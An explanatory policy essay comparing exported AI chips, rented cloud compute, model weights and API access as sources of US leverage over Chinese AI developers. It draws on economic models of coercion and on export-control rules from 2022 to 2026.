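# Selling AI Access Instead of Hardware: Chips, Rented Compute, Model Weights and APIs as Levers over Rivals

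## Four ways to share AI with a rival

A country whose companies lead in artificial intelligence (AI) can supply it to a rival in four ways. Its companies can export the specialized chips that AI runs on, rent out computing power on chips they keep, hand over a finished AI model, or keep the model and sell its answers request by request. The United States and China are the main case. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but for most of that time Chinese companies could rent similar chips in other countries with few legal obstacles. The four ways differ in what the rival still has once supply stops and in how much pressure the supplier can exert by threatening to stop.

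### How companies build and run a model

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list data, algorithms and computing power ("compute") as the three technical inputs to an AI model. During training, software passes enormous amounts of text, images and other data through a mathematical network and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its outputs. These numbers, called the model weights, are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough suitable chips can run the model.

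Running a trained model is called inference. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular services produce so many answers that inference already used most AI compute in 2024, Sastry and colleagues estimate. A country therefore needs chips both to build models and to use them at scale.

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100. Developers link thousands of AI chips into a cluster, which sits in a data center, a building with the electricity, cooling and network connections it needs. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers and get back the output. API providers normally charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word.

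Several companies usually own different parts of this. Nvidia designs a chip, a large cloud company buys and houses it, an AI developer rents it to train a model whose weights the developer owns, and a customer pays the developer for API access. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, get almost all of their compute from cloud companies. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon.

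Because companies can use chips they don't own, national totals don't show how much compute Chinese developers actually use. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, but this excludes smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorts large machines by location and places 15% of their total performance in China and about 75% in the United States, but cautions that users elsewhere can access many of the machines remotely.

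### Counting compute

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, has its own measure of computing power, total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs a little under 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) use the same rate in *Silent Saboteurs*, equating 790,000,000 TPP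 with roughly 50,000 H100s. The threshold in the newest US rule on rented compute is 12,000,000 TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s.

Both units, H100e and TPP, measure arithmetic speed but don't measure other things that matter in a large cluster, such as the speed of the links between chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that Nvidia got the H800, a version of the H100 made for China, under the October 2022 limits by slowing these links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

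### What each channel hands over

The table runs from the channel that leaves the most in the buyer's hands to the one that leaves the least.

| Channel | What the buyer gets | What the supplier keeps | What the buyer has the day after supply stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips | The hardware | The chip design and the next generation of chips | Every chip already delivered, for building and running any model |
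| Model weights | A copy of the model | The training data, the methods and later versions | The copy, to run and alter on whatever chips it has |
| Rented compute | Time on chips, for its own software | The chips, the data center and the off switch | No chips, but every model and result it has copied out |
| API access | The model's outputs | The weights, control of the servers and the off switch | The outputs it has saved |

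A chip is the most general of these assets, because the same chip can train one model this month and serve a different one the next. The seller also cannot recall it after delivery. Nvidia has software that can report which country some of its newer chips are running in, but Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, note that the company cannot use it to switch a chip off. A cut-off therefore affects only the chips that the buyer has not yet received, and a buyer who expects one can stock up. When Chinese regulators cleared an Nvidia acquisition in 2020, they required the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, which the Congressional Research Service says may help them stockpile.

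A buyer of model weights gets a finished model rather than the hardware to make models. Sastry and colleagues consider trained models much harder to control than hardware because one party can share them without giving up its own copy. The buyer can also train the model further on its own data, and the supplier cannot later undo that. If the supplier cuts off access, the buyer loses the next version. Running the model still requires chips, so weights are worth less to a country short of compute than to one with spare data centers.

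Unlike a chip seller, a provider of rented compute can in principle reduce or revoke access in real time, and it already meters usage for billing, as Tang and Tran point out. But the customer runs its own software on the machines and keeps the results. A Chinese developer that rents a cluster for three months, trains a model and downloads the weights has that model permanently. It also knows how the model was made, which someone who only receives a copy of another company's weights does not. The table is ordered by what the supplier delivers, and a renter who finishes training before access is cut off may still end up better placed than a buyer of weights. A renter who loses access halfway through a training run gets much less for its money, and a company that also serves its users from rented chips must immediately find replacements.

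API access gives the customer the least. The supplier keeps the weights and can refuse further requests. The customer still has the text, code and analysis it has already received, and any product it has built with them, but a product that calls the model each time someone uses it stops working until its owner connects it to another model. The customer can also use saved outputs to train a competing model, a practice known as distillation.

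### Arrangements that look alike

The US government has less direct control over rented servers when they belong to a Malaysian company that bought American chips than when they belong to an American cloud company, though a user in Shanghai would notice little difference. The chips have already left American hands, and the foreign operator decides whether to cut off access. The US government can influence that operator through conditions on the original export or by threatening to withhold the next shipment. The same company can also be involved in two channels, as a lawful provider of rented compute and a suspected source of leaked hardware. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, some of them in Malaysia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that it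 is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China itself.

An American cloud company, by contrast, has its own hand on the switch and answers to American courts wherever its servers stand.

Weights, too, reach customers in two ways. Some developers publish them for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Anyone who has downloaded R1 can keep running it without DeepSeek's cooperation, and DeepSeek cannot take the copies back. A developer can instead install closed weights on one customer's machines, under a contract that forbids copying and perhaps with encryption. The developer then knows who has the model and can stop updating it. Whether it can also disable the installed copy depends on the technical protection and on how hard the customer tries to get around it.

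APIs and rented servers are the easiest pair to confuse, since both work over a network and charge by use. A customer renting a server chooses the software, can load any model it has and can take files away, while an API customer gets answers from a model that someone else has chosen and controls. It also matters whether a model's weights are public, because other companies can then offer the same model. In prices that Goujon and colleagues collected in early 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 through its own API. Nebius, a cloud company outside China, used the public weights to offer R1 at $0.80 and $2.40. A customer that lost access to DeepSeek's API could have moved to Nebius for a modest premium, or rented a server and run R1 there. OpenAI's comparable o1 model cost $15 and $60, and nobody else could offer it without OpenAI's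 consent because its weights were private.

### How US export controls work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS administers, gives the president authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. To export a controlled item, the exporter needs a license for that particular transaction. BIS judges some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

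Two lists determine much of who faces US export restrictions. The Entity List names organizations that may not receive controlled goods without a license. Country Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and the strictest chip rules apply to this group and to Macau. Companies can sidestep a list of names fairly easily. In November 2020 Huawei, which was on the Entity List, sold its Honor phone business to a group of buyers tied to the Chinese state. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never listed Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. Since November 2023, BIS has also considered where a company is headquartered when applying its advanced chip rules, so a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license even if it operates in an otherwise unrestricted country. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of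 License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (BIS, 2026) repeats this requirement.

These controls depend on an item moving. The Act covers the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer of items", but when a company in Shenzhen rents time on a server in Malaysia, the server stays where it is. Tang reports that Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that the existing physical controls did not reach such access, and that the House has passed his bill to extend them. A rental also goes on for months and may change in size and purpose, which makes it harder to control than a single shipment that an official can approve or refuse.

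The experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought the problem manageable for data centers overseas, because the government can write limits on users into the license for the chips. They found servers on American soil harder, since there may be no export to attach a condition to. The remote access rule of November 2026 therefore works through the chips in the data center. Its aim, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is "further aligning" protections on remote access with those on physical shipment. (An executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in US government documents.) API output is even less like a shipped good than server time is.

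### US policy from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses to export Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to the slightly weaker chips Nvidia had since designed for Chinese customers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips in most of the world and for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the US imposed a license requirement on the H20, by then Nvidia's main chip for China (Caixin Global, 2025), and in August BIS approved H20 sales on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS moved the much stronger H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and a separate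 proclamation put a 25% tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States for testing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant compute to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, and for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

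## What makes a supply relation a lever

US export rules now let the government stop many sales and rentals of AI chips, but a threat to do so would not necessarily change what China does. A supply relation is a lever only if the buyer would rather change its conduct than lose the supply, which depends largely on how well the buyer could manage without it.

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out much of this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's economic pressure on its smaller neighbors in mind. He argued that trade strengthens a country in two ways. Imports supply its army and industry, which he called the supply effect. The influence effect comes from other countries' need for the trade, because the more they gain from it, the more they would lose if it stopped. A country that wants influence therefore has to make the trade valuable to the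 other side first.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025), in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, turn this idea into something one can calculate. A supplier makes a demand and threatens to cut off a buyer that refuses. The buyer compares complying, and keeping its supply, with refusing and making do. The most the supplier can demand is the gap between the buyer's position with full supply and its position after a cut-off:

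Loss from a cut-off = value of continued supply − value of the best substitute

Both values are net of what the buyer pays, and the substitute includes anything the buyer still has from earlier deliveries. Suppose a lab earns $100 million a year from work on rented American chips and could earn $70 million with the next-best arrangement. Losing access to the chips would cost it $30 million, so it will give in to a demand that costs it $20 million and refuse one that costs it $40 million.

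For a whole country that buys many inputs, Clayton and colleagues derive the loss, measured in the logarithm of output, as:

Loss = β/(σ − 1) × ln[1/(1 − Ω)]

Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes to inputs the supplier could withhold. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily producers can replace one input with another, and β measures how strongly output responds to inputs overall. The formula applies only when σ is above 1, because at or below that level losing any one input stops production. With β at 0.8 and half of all spending exposed, a country loses about 13 percent of its output if σ is 5 and about 24 percent if σ is 3. These values are only illustrative. The derivation also assumes an economy too small to affect world prices, which China's is not, so the formula is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for estimating the size of the loss.

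### Market share, denial and surveillance

A supplier with a very large market share can still have little leverage if buyers can switch easily. In the same formula, a supplier that controls 85 percent of a country's inputs can cut the country's output by about 32 percent if σ is 5, but only about 8 percent if σ is 20, when switching is easier. Additional share matters most when the supplier is already close to complete control. With σ at 5, going from 40 to 50 percent raises the loss from 10 to 13 percent of output, while going from 85 to 95 percent raises it from 32 to 45. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that the last 10 percent of supply may be enough of an alternative for a medium-sized economy to withstand pressure.

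The five American hyperscalers have 70 percent of the world's AI compute. This gives Washington less leverage over any one Chinese lab than the share suggests, because a lab needs only a small part of the remaining 30 percent, though much of that also runs on American chips.

Denial aims instead to keep the rival weak. It needs no demand, and it works if the rival ends up with less than it would have had. In Hirschman's terms, a government that denies chips to a rival is targeting the supply effect, while one that uses them as a lever is using the influence effect. The same measure can serve both aims at different times. Clayton and colleagues note that the threat of sanctions failed to stop Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022, but the sanctions themselves may still have weakened the Russian economy and made the war harder to continue.

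The two aims conflict. The United States cannot threaten to stop selling China a chip that it already refuses to sell. It can offer to resume sales if China meets a condition, which economists count as a "positive threat". Such an offer has one advantage over a threat to cut off supply. A buyer that refuses a demand and does without the good also escapes later coercion, so threats of punishment are partly self-defeating in a long relationship. But fulfilling the offer gives the rival the capability that denial would withhold.

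Surveillance is a third use of a supplier's position. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) distinguish a "chokepoint effect", the ability to cut others off from a network, from a "panopticon effect", the ability to watch what passes through it. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose messaging system carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The United States and its allies could read the traffic and exclude a target, as long as they agreed. Farrell and Newman argue that on the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to order that other countries be cut off.

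A supplier can learn from monitoring a customer without making a threat or getting the customer to give in to anything. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a compute provider already knows how much each customer uses. The provider loses this information about a customer if it cuts that customer off. A government that mainly wants to know who is training large models therefore has a reason to keep the customers it would otherwise threaten.

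### What a threat needs to work

The supplier's government must first be able to stop the supply. According to Farrell and Newman, this requires both jurisdiction over the companies involved and suitable domestic laws and agencies. Until the remote access rule of November 2026, the United States had jurisdiction over American cloud companies but lacked much of the law it needed to stop them from renting out computing power, because its chip controls covered shipments and did not clearly cover rentals.

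The supplier's power also depends on whether a cut-off holds. Russia has obtained many Western goods through Turkey and Central Asia despite the sanctions. Clayton and colleagues model this leakage by giving the cut-off a probability of success, and the supplier's power is proportional to that probability. If cutting off the lab in the example would work six times in ten, the lab's expected loss falls from $30 million to $18 million, and it will refuse the $20 million demand.

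A supply relation gives the seller leverage only if the buyer's substitutes are worse or slow to arrive. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, describe strategic inputs as widely used, valuable to the buyer and hard to replace. Advanced chips fit this description if the United States controls most of the world's supply, other chips are clearly inferior, and chips make a large difference to the buyer's productivity. How long the gap lasts matters as much as its size. If a buyer needs two years to bring an equally good substitute into use, a cut-off hurts it only for those two years.

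Threats work best when the supplier can aim them at one user. Exported chips are hard to target this way. Egan and Heim observe that a few chips in a harmless laboratory may be no concern, but someone can later pool them with others, out of American sight. A cloud provider can restrict one account and leave the rest alone, though officials may not use that precision. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic, after someone found a way around its safeguards, and the resulting shutdown affected all users. According to Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, it caused a backlash among companies and middle-sized powers, and made models with public weights more attractive because nobody can revoke access to them. Customers who lose service along with the target have reason to reconsider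 their own dependence on the supplier.

The choice of target also limits what the supplier can ask for. A single company is easier to push than a government because it weighs only its own losses, but it can give only what it controls. A Chinese lab could drop a military contract to keep its cloud account, but it could not change Beijing's policy on Taiwan. To influence that policy, Washington would need the Chinese government to care enough about the losses of many labs at once, and a government can soften those losses in more ways than a lab can. The United States could also tie chips to something else China needs, such as access to dollar payments. Clayton and colleagues consider such "joint threats" particularly effective because refusing one demand then puts several relationships at risk.

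The buyer has to believe the threat to cut off supply, but carrying it out usually hurts the supplier too. A chip company that stops selling to one country must find other customers, perhaps at a lower price. Reputation can make such a threat believable, since a supplier that backs down once encourages others to defy it. The buyer must also believe that complying will keep the supply going. If it expects to lose its supply either way, it has nothing to gain by giving in.

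Finally, stopping supply should hurt the supplier less than the buyer. Strictly, the supplier only has to prefer carrying out the threat to backing down, which it might do even at a heavy loss. But a supplier with more to lose is open to pressure. China controls much of the supply of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries, and Goujon and colleagues describe Beijing as ready to restrict that supply in retaliation for tighter controls. A fair estimate of American leverage has to include the losses from such retaliation, which may fall on companies that sell no AI.

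### Buyers who prepare

A buyer that expects a cut-off will try to improve its substitute beforehand. Suppose the lab in the example could spend money now on adapting its software to other chips, and so earn $85 million after a cut-off instead of $70 million. If it puts the chance of a cut-off at 20 percent, the preparation is worth up to $3 million to it. At 60 percent, that rises to $9 million. Doing the work halves the lab's loss from a cut-off to $15 million, and so halves the supplier's leverage, even if the supplier never carries out a threat. The lab will then refuse the $20 million demand.

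Clayton and colleagues mention that many Western manufacturers already have a "China+1" policy of keeping at least one supplier independent of China. Governments have more reason to prepare for a cut-off, because it affects their security as well as company profits. In the simplest model in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, every country that expects coercion subsidizes its home alternative and stops using the dominant supplier entirely. All of them end up poorer than they would have been with no coercion and no defenses against it. That result is extreme, and the model has only one dominant power, so it leaves out a contest in which China has chokepoints of its own. Still, it seems hard to dispute that expecting coercion pushes countries toward home alternatives, and China's drive for a self-sufficient chip supply chain is at least consistent with this.

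A supplier can respond by committing itself to limited use of cut-offs, for instance through an international organization. Buyers then have less reason to prepare for them, and the supplier can end up with more power than if it had kept every option open. Good service at a low price has a similar effect. Egan and Heim suggest that easy access to American cloud computing makes developers more reliant on American software and less inclined to build their own. A supplier that wants to keep its leverage for a crisis therefore has to use it sparingly in ordinary times, while one that wants concessions every year should expect its buyers to leave. Neither approach is much use to a government that regards every month of supply as dangerous in itself.

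### Selling and leasing durable goods

Economists have studied a related problem since Ronald Coase's *Durability and Monopoly* (1972), which asked why anyone would pay a monopoly price for something that lasts. Once a monopolist has sold to its keenest customers, it can make more money by cutting the price and selling to the rest. Customers foresee this and wait, so the monopolist can't get the high price. Coase's remedies included leasing the good, making it less durable, and promising to buy it back.

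Jeremy Bulow's *Durable-Goods Monopolists* (1982) compared leasing and selling in a model with two periods. Suppose a machine lasts two years and costs nothing to make, and 100 firms could each use one, with values spread evenly from $0 to $100 a year. A monopolist that leases will charge $50 a year, and fifty firms will take a machine each year, for a total of $5,000 over the two years. If it sells instead, it earns the most by selling 40 machines for $90 each in the first year and 30 more for $30 each in the second, which brings in $4,500. It can't charge the first buyers more, because they know cheaper machines are coming.

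Part of Coase's argument applies to chips. Buyers can keep using the chips they own, which weakens a supplier's later threats in much the same way as it weakens its later prices. Leasing helps with both, and the proposal to rent chips to China instead of selling them relies on that. But Coase's monopolist wants profit, while a government wants a change in behavior and may accept lower revenue to get it. Customers also wait when they expect the price to fall, but buy early and stock up when they expect a cut-off.

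Chips also lose much of their commercial value while they still work, because newer ones do the same job faster and with less electricity. A lab that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying new generations. Technical progress therefore has some of the same effect as Coase's second remedy, and it gives a chip seller more hold over its customers than a seller of land has. That hold weakens if progress slows, or if the buyer decides older chips are good enough.

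Leasing compute is also less of a lease than it looks, because the customer keeps any models it has trained.

### One lab and four channels

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. A lab gets the same computing value through one of the four channels for a year, and then the supplier stops without warning. An index of 100 stands for what the lab would have had at each later date with uninterrupted supply, including the newer chips or models it would have received. In every case the lab owns enough ordinary chips to run a finished model but not to train one. It starts with no substitute, and the supplier's cut-off is complete. The remaining assumptions differ by channel:

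- The lab keeps exported chips, and their value relative to continued supply halves every two years.
- It keeps purchased model weights, whose relative value halves every six months as better models appear.
- With rented compute, half of the lab's value comes from models that it has trained and copied out, and these age like purchased weights. The other half comes from using the chips, and the lab loses it at once.
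- With API access, the lab's saved outputs are worth 10 on the first day and also lose half their value every six months.

The last column of the table adds up the shortfall over two years and expresses it in months of full supply.

| Channel | Retained after one day | After six months | After two years | Total loss, in months of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips | 100 | 84 | 50 | 6.7 |
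| Model weights | 100 | 50 | 6 | 15.9 |
| Rented compute | 50 | 25 | 3 | 19.9 |
| API access | 10 | 5 | 1 | 23.2 |

A chip seller's threat gives it almost no leverage in the first weeks, because the lab has lost nothing yet. If the supplier needs an answer within a month, only rented compute and API access give it much leverage. Over two years, an API customer loses about three and a half times as much as a chip owner.

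Now suppose that a domestic substitute is available from the first day, always performs half as well as continued supply, and costs the same. The lab uses either the substitute or what it has kept, whichever is better.

| Channel | Available after one day | After six months | After two years | Total loss, in months of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips | 100 | 84 | 50 | 6.7 |
| Model weights | 100 | 50 | 50 | 10.7 |
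| Rented compute | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.0 |
| API access | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.0 |

The substitute roughly halves the API supplier's leverage but doesn't change the chip seller's, because the delivered chips are better than the substitute for the whole two years. API access still gives 1.8 times as much leverage as chip sales, down from 3.5 times. After two years, the lab is in the same position whichever channel it used.

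Some of these results depend on the assumptions. A lab whose rental ends halfway through its first training run, with no copies saved, starts at 0 in the first table instead of 50, and one that has just finished the only model it needs starts near 100. A lab that could run domestic chips alongside its American ones would lose less than the 6.7 months shown, which would widen the gap between hardware and access again. The most important assumption is how fast chips lose value. If their relative value halved every six months, as the models' does here, a chip seller could cause the same 15.9 months of loss as a seller of weights, and access would lose much of its advantage over hardware.

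## The argument for renting instead of selling

The idea of renting computing power to China instead of selling it chips grew out of a dispute over a gap in US export controls, which let Chinese companies rent chips that they could no longer buy. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned these rentals. Egan and Heim thought a complete ban would be a mistake, because they expected American cloud companies to lose business while China built up its own capacity or found computing power elsewhere. In their know-your-customer paper, published that October, they proposed letting the rentals continue with checks on the largest customers.

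Two months later the same researchers took the proposal to BIS, which had asked for public comments. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) compared a government's control over exported chips with its control over cloud compute. A government can decide where a chip goes first, but it has little control over who ends up using the chip and none over what they use it for. With cloud compute, it could also restrict particular users, limit how much each one uses, and tighten those limits later.

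Heim and Egan recommended that BIS stop American providers from renting very large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List. They suggested a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which President Biden's October 2023 executive order had used to define the largest training runs. Other Chinese customers could keep renting for the time being. If new models turned out to be dangerous, the government could quickly extend the restriction to all of China.

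At that point nobody was proposing rental as a replacement for chip sales, since sales had already stopped. That changed in August 2025, when President Trump announced the revenue-sharing deal for Nvidia's H20 sales to China. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) appeared the same week. Supporters of the H20 sales wanted to earn money and keep China dependent on American technology. RAND argued that renting would achieve much the same without giving up control of the chips.

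### Six premises

The argument has six premises:

1. The seller cannot recall a chip after delivery.
2. The supplier can shut off rented compute at any time.
3. The provider knows who its customers are and how much compute each one uses.
4. Each renewal of a rental is a chance to bargain.
5. The supplier earns more by renting.
6. The renter gains no lasting capacity.

RAND makes the first five more or less explicitly. The last one underlies its claim that renting would let the United States "permanently maintain its AI chip edge".

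Washington cannot cut off access to the chips that Nvidia has sold so far, but it might be able to do so with future chips. Heim and Egan mention that manufacturers could build in mechanisms to restrict who uses a chip and for what, though researchers were still working on this in 2023. Even if this becomes practical, a Chinese buyer who knows that Washington can disable its chips would bear the costs of owning them and still risk losing access, as a renter does. It would probably pay less for such chips, or buy Chinese ones.

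The power to shut off rented compute is less certain, because a customer can switch providers. In early November 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described how Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, was looking for Nvidia chips at smaller European cloud companies. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Fist, 2024) had already suggested that where foreign providers can replace American ones, the United States may do better to keep the customer and retain some insight and leverage.

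The remote access rule of November 2026 partly answers this objection, because it applies to American chips in other companies' data centers. Within days of its announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips in Indonesia*. The United States can evidently interrupt rentals well beyond its own companies' servers, though stopping a new deal is easier than cutting off customers already using a cluster, and Moonshot may still find a provider willing to ignore the rule.

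A provider's knowledge of its customers is also limited. A Chinese company can rent through a shell company or split its work among several providers, so that none of them sees the total. Heim and Egan would require providers to check who ultimately owns each customer and to share information about customers near the threshold. Smaller projects are easier to disguise, but Heim and Egan point out that the biggest runs are hard to hide. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s and cost at least $350 million at 2023 prices, and only a handful of companies could place such an order.

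The premise that renting allows bargaining at each renewal looks like the weakest of the six. RAND contrasts frequent renewals with chips that buyers replace only every three to four years. But *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. On those figures, chip buyers come back sooner than renters. Buyers rarely take all their chips at once, and BIS can require a license for each shipment, so a government that rations sales can also bargain regularly.

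Supporters of renting can answer that the government doesn't have to wait for a contract to expire. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said after the November rule that everyone in China would have less advanced compute "no matter when" they had started leasing (Chan 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). His remarks suggest that long leases give little protection. If so, the leverage comes from the power to interrupt a contract, and renewals add little to it. The provider and the customer negotiate the price and length of a renewal themselves, and the US government can influence it only if they need its permission.

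RAND argues that renting pays better than selling because Nvidia earns money by selling chips to a cloud company, which then earns money by renting them to China. RAND gives no figures, and adding the two revenues together would count some of the money twice, because the cloud company pays for the chips out of the rent. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip for $30,000 and the cloud company rents it out for a total of $60,000 over its life. American companies would collect $30,000 from China by selling the chip and $60,000 by renting it out, but the extra $30,000 also has to cover electricity, buildings and staff. The US government would also need to replace its 15 percent share of chip sales. Trump had at first asked for 20 percent (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*).

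Even that gain depends on who else wants the chips. If they are scarce, the cloud company can rent them to somebody else, and Chinese customers add little to its income. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, while Asian data centers were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. One month's price change can have many causes, but a fall of only 7 percent suggests that data centers can replace Chinese customers without losing much revenue. This weakens the revenue argument for renting but makes a threat to cut those customers off more believable.

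### When a foreign company owns the data center

Most of the argument for renting assumes that an American company owns the data center. If a Malaysian company owns it, the US government can act only indirectly, and it can't recall the chips from Malaysia any more than it could from China. The Malaysian company also keeps the usage records, negotiates renewals and collects the rent, while Nvidia gets paid once, as it would for a chip sold to China. Only the part of the argument about what the customer keeps when the rental ends doesn't depend on who owns the data center.

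Chinese companies seem to have chosen where to rent compute with this in mind. Tan finds solid evidence that they rent in other countries and much less evidence that they rent in the United States. He writes that this is likely because Washington has more power to collect intelligence within its own borders. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the government obtain information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers.

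A policy of renting instead of selling would therefore have to move Chinese customers into American-owned data centers, and they are unlikely to go there while they can get the same chips elsewhere. Tan warns that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States, so he argues for restricting both. Someone who accepts RAND's argument could instead see that shift as the policy's goal.

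### What a tenant takes home

A Chinese lab that trains a model on rented chips can keep the model, so the premise that renting gives it no lasting capacity is false as stated. How much this weakens the argument depends on when the provider cuts off access and what the lab needs the chips for.

Heim and Egan describe a training run in which a lab uses 48,000 H100s for 60 days. The Chinese developer Z.AI planned about three trillion parameters, the individual numbers in a model's weights, for its next flagship model. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size would take up six terabytes, which the lab could copy out in 80 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits per second. If the US government cut the lab off a week after the run finished, the lab would already have had its own copy for days, so the threat of a cut-off would not limit its use of that model.

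A cut-off one week before the end would hurt more, though perhaps less than one would expect. Labs save copies of an unfinished model so they can resume training after a fault, and a lab that fears a cut-off can also store copies on its own machines. To finish in another two months, it would need about 800 H100s of its own for each day left on the original schedule. That comes to 5,600 if seven of the 60 days are left and 40,000 if it loses access after ten days. The supplier's leverage over any one run is therefore greatest at the start and shrinks every day. These figures assume that the replacement chips are as efficient and that the lab's software runs on them, which is doubtful if a different company makes them.

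The provider could try to prevent the copying, but it would have to control which files the customer takes out. A lab whose weights are its most valuable asset would be unlikely to accept that control. Heim and Egan's scheme deliberately avoids inspecting a customer's work and relies mainly on records that providers already keep for billing.

The problem also affects their advice to let most rentals continue until models prove dangerous. They reasoned that American developers, being ahead, would discover the dangers first, giving the government time to act. That works only if the American lead is longer than a Chinese training run plus the time the government needs to react. With a four-month lead and a two-month training run, officials would have two months to recognize the danger, agree on a response and carry it out.

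But a lab needs more than one model. The Business Times, citing people familiar with Moonshot's plans, reports that the company usually puts out a major release every six months and expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Over two years, that would mean at most two releases instead of four. If the cut-off came just after a release, though, users would notice nothing for six months, because no major model would have been due before then.

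Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, may show what happens when a lab loses compute before it finishes training. Z.AI had hoped to complete training and release the model by the end of 2026, but the November rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. American companies' safeguards against distillation had already delayed GLM-5.5, so the rule accounts for only part of the delay.

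Tencent's Lau also expects the rule to affect the training schedules of his company's next models. All of these forecasts date from the first ten days after the announcement, and the companies have an interest in how Washington sees the effects. Still, in all of them the main effect of a cut-off is to delay the next model. That delay gives the United States something to bargain with, provided it can wait several months for an answer. But a cut-off doesn't help a government keep a particular capability out of China if Chinese companies could rent the chips until the day before.

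A company that serves its users from rented chips faces a more immediate loss. Suppose it needs 10,000 rented chips to run its service around the clock and has 4,000 similar ones at home. If it were cut off, it could handle only 40 percent of its traffic or move everyone to a smaller, worse model. A saved copy of the weights wouldn't replace the lost chips. RAND's argument for renting largely holds for this kind of customer.

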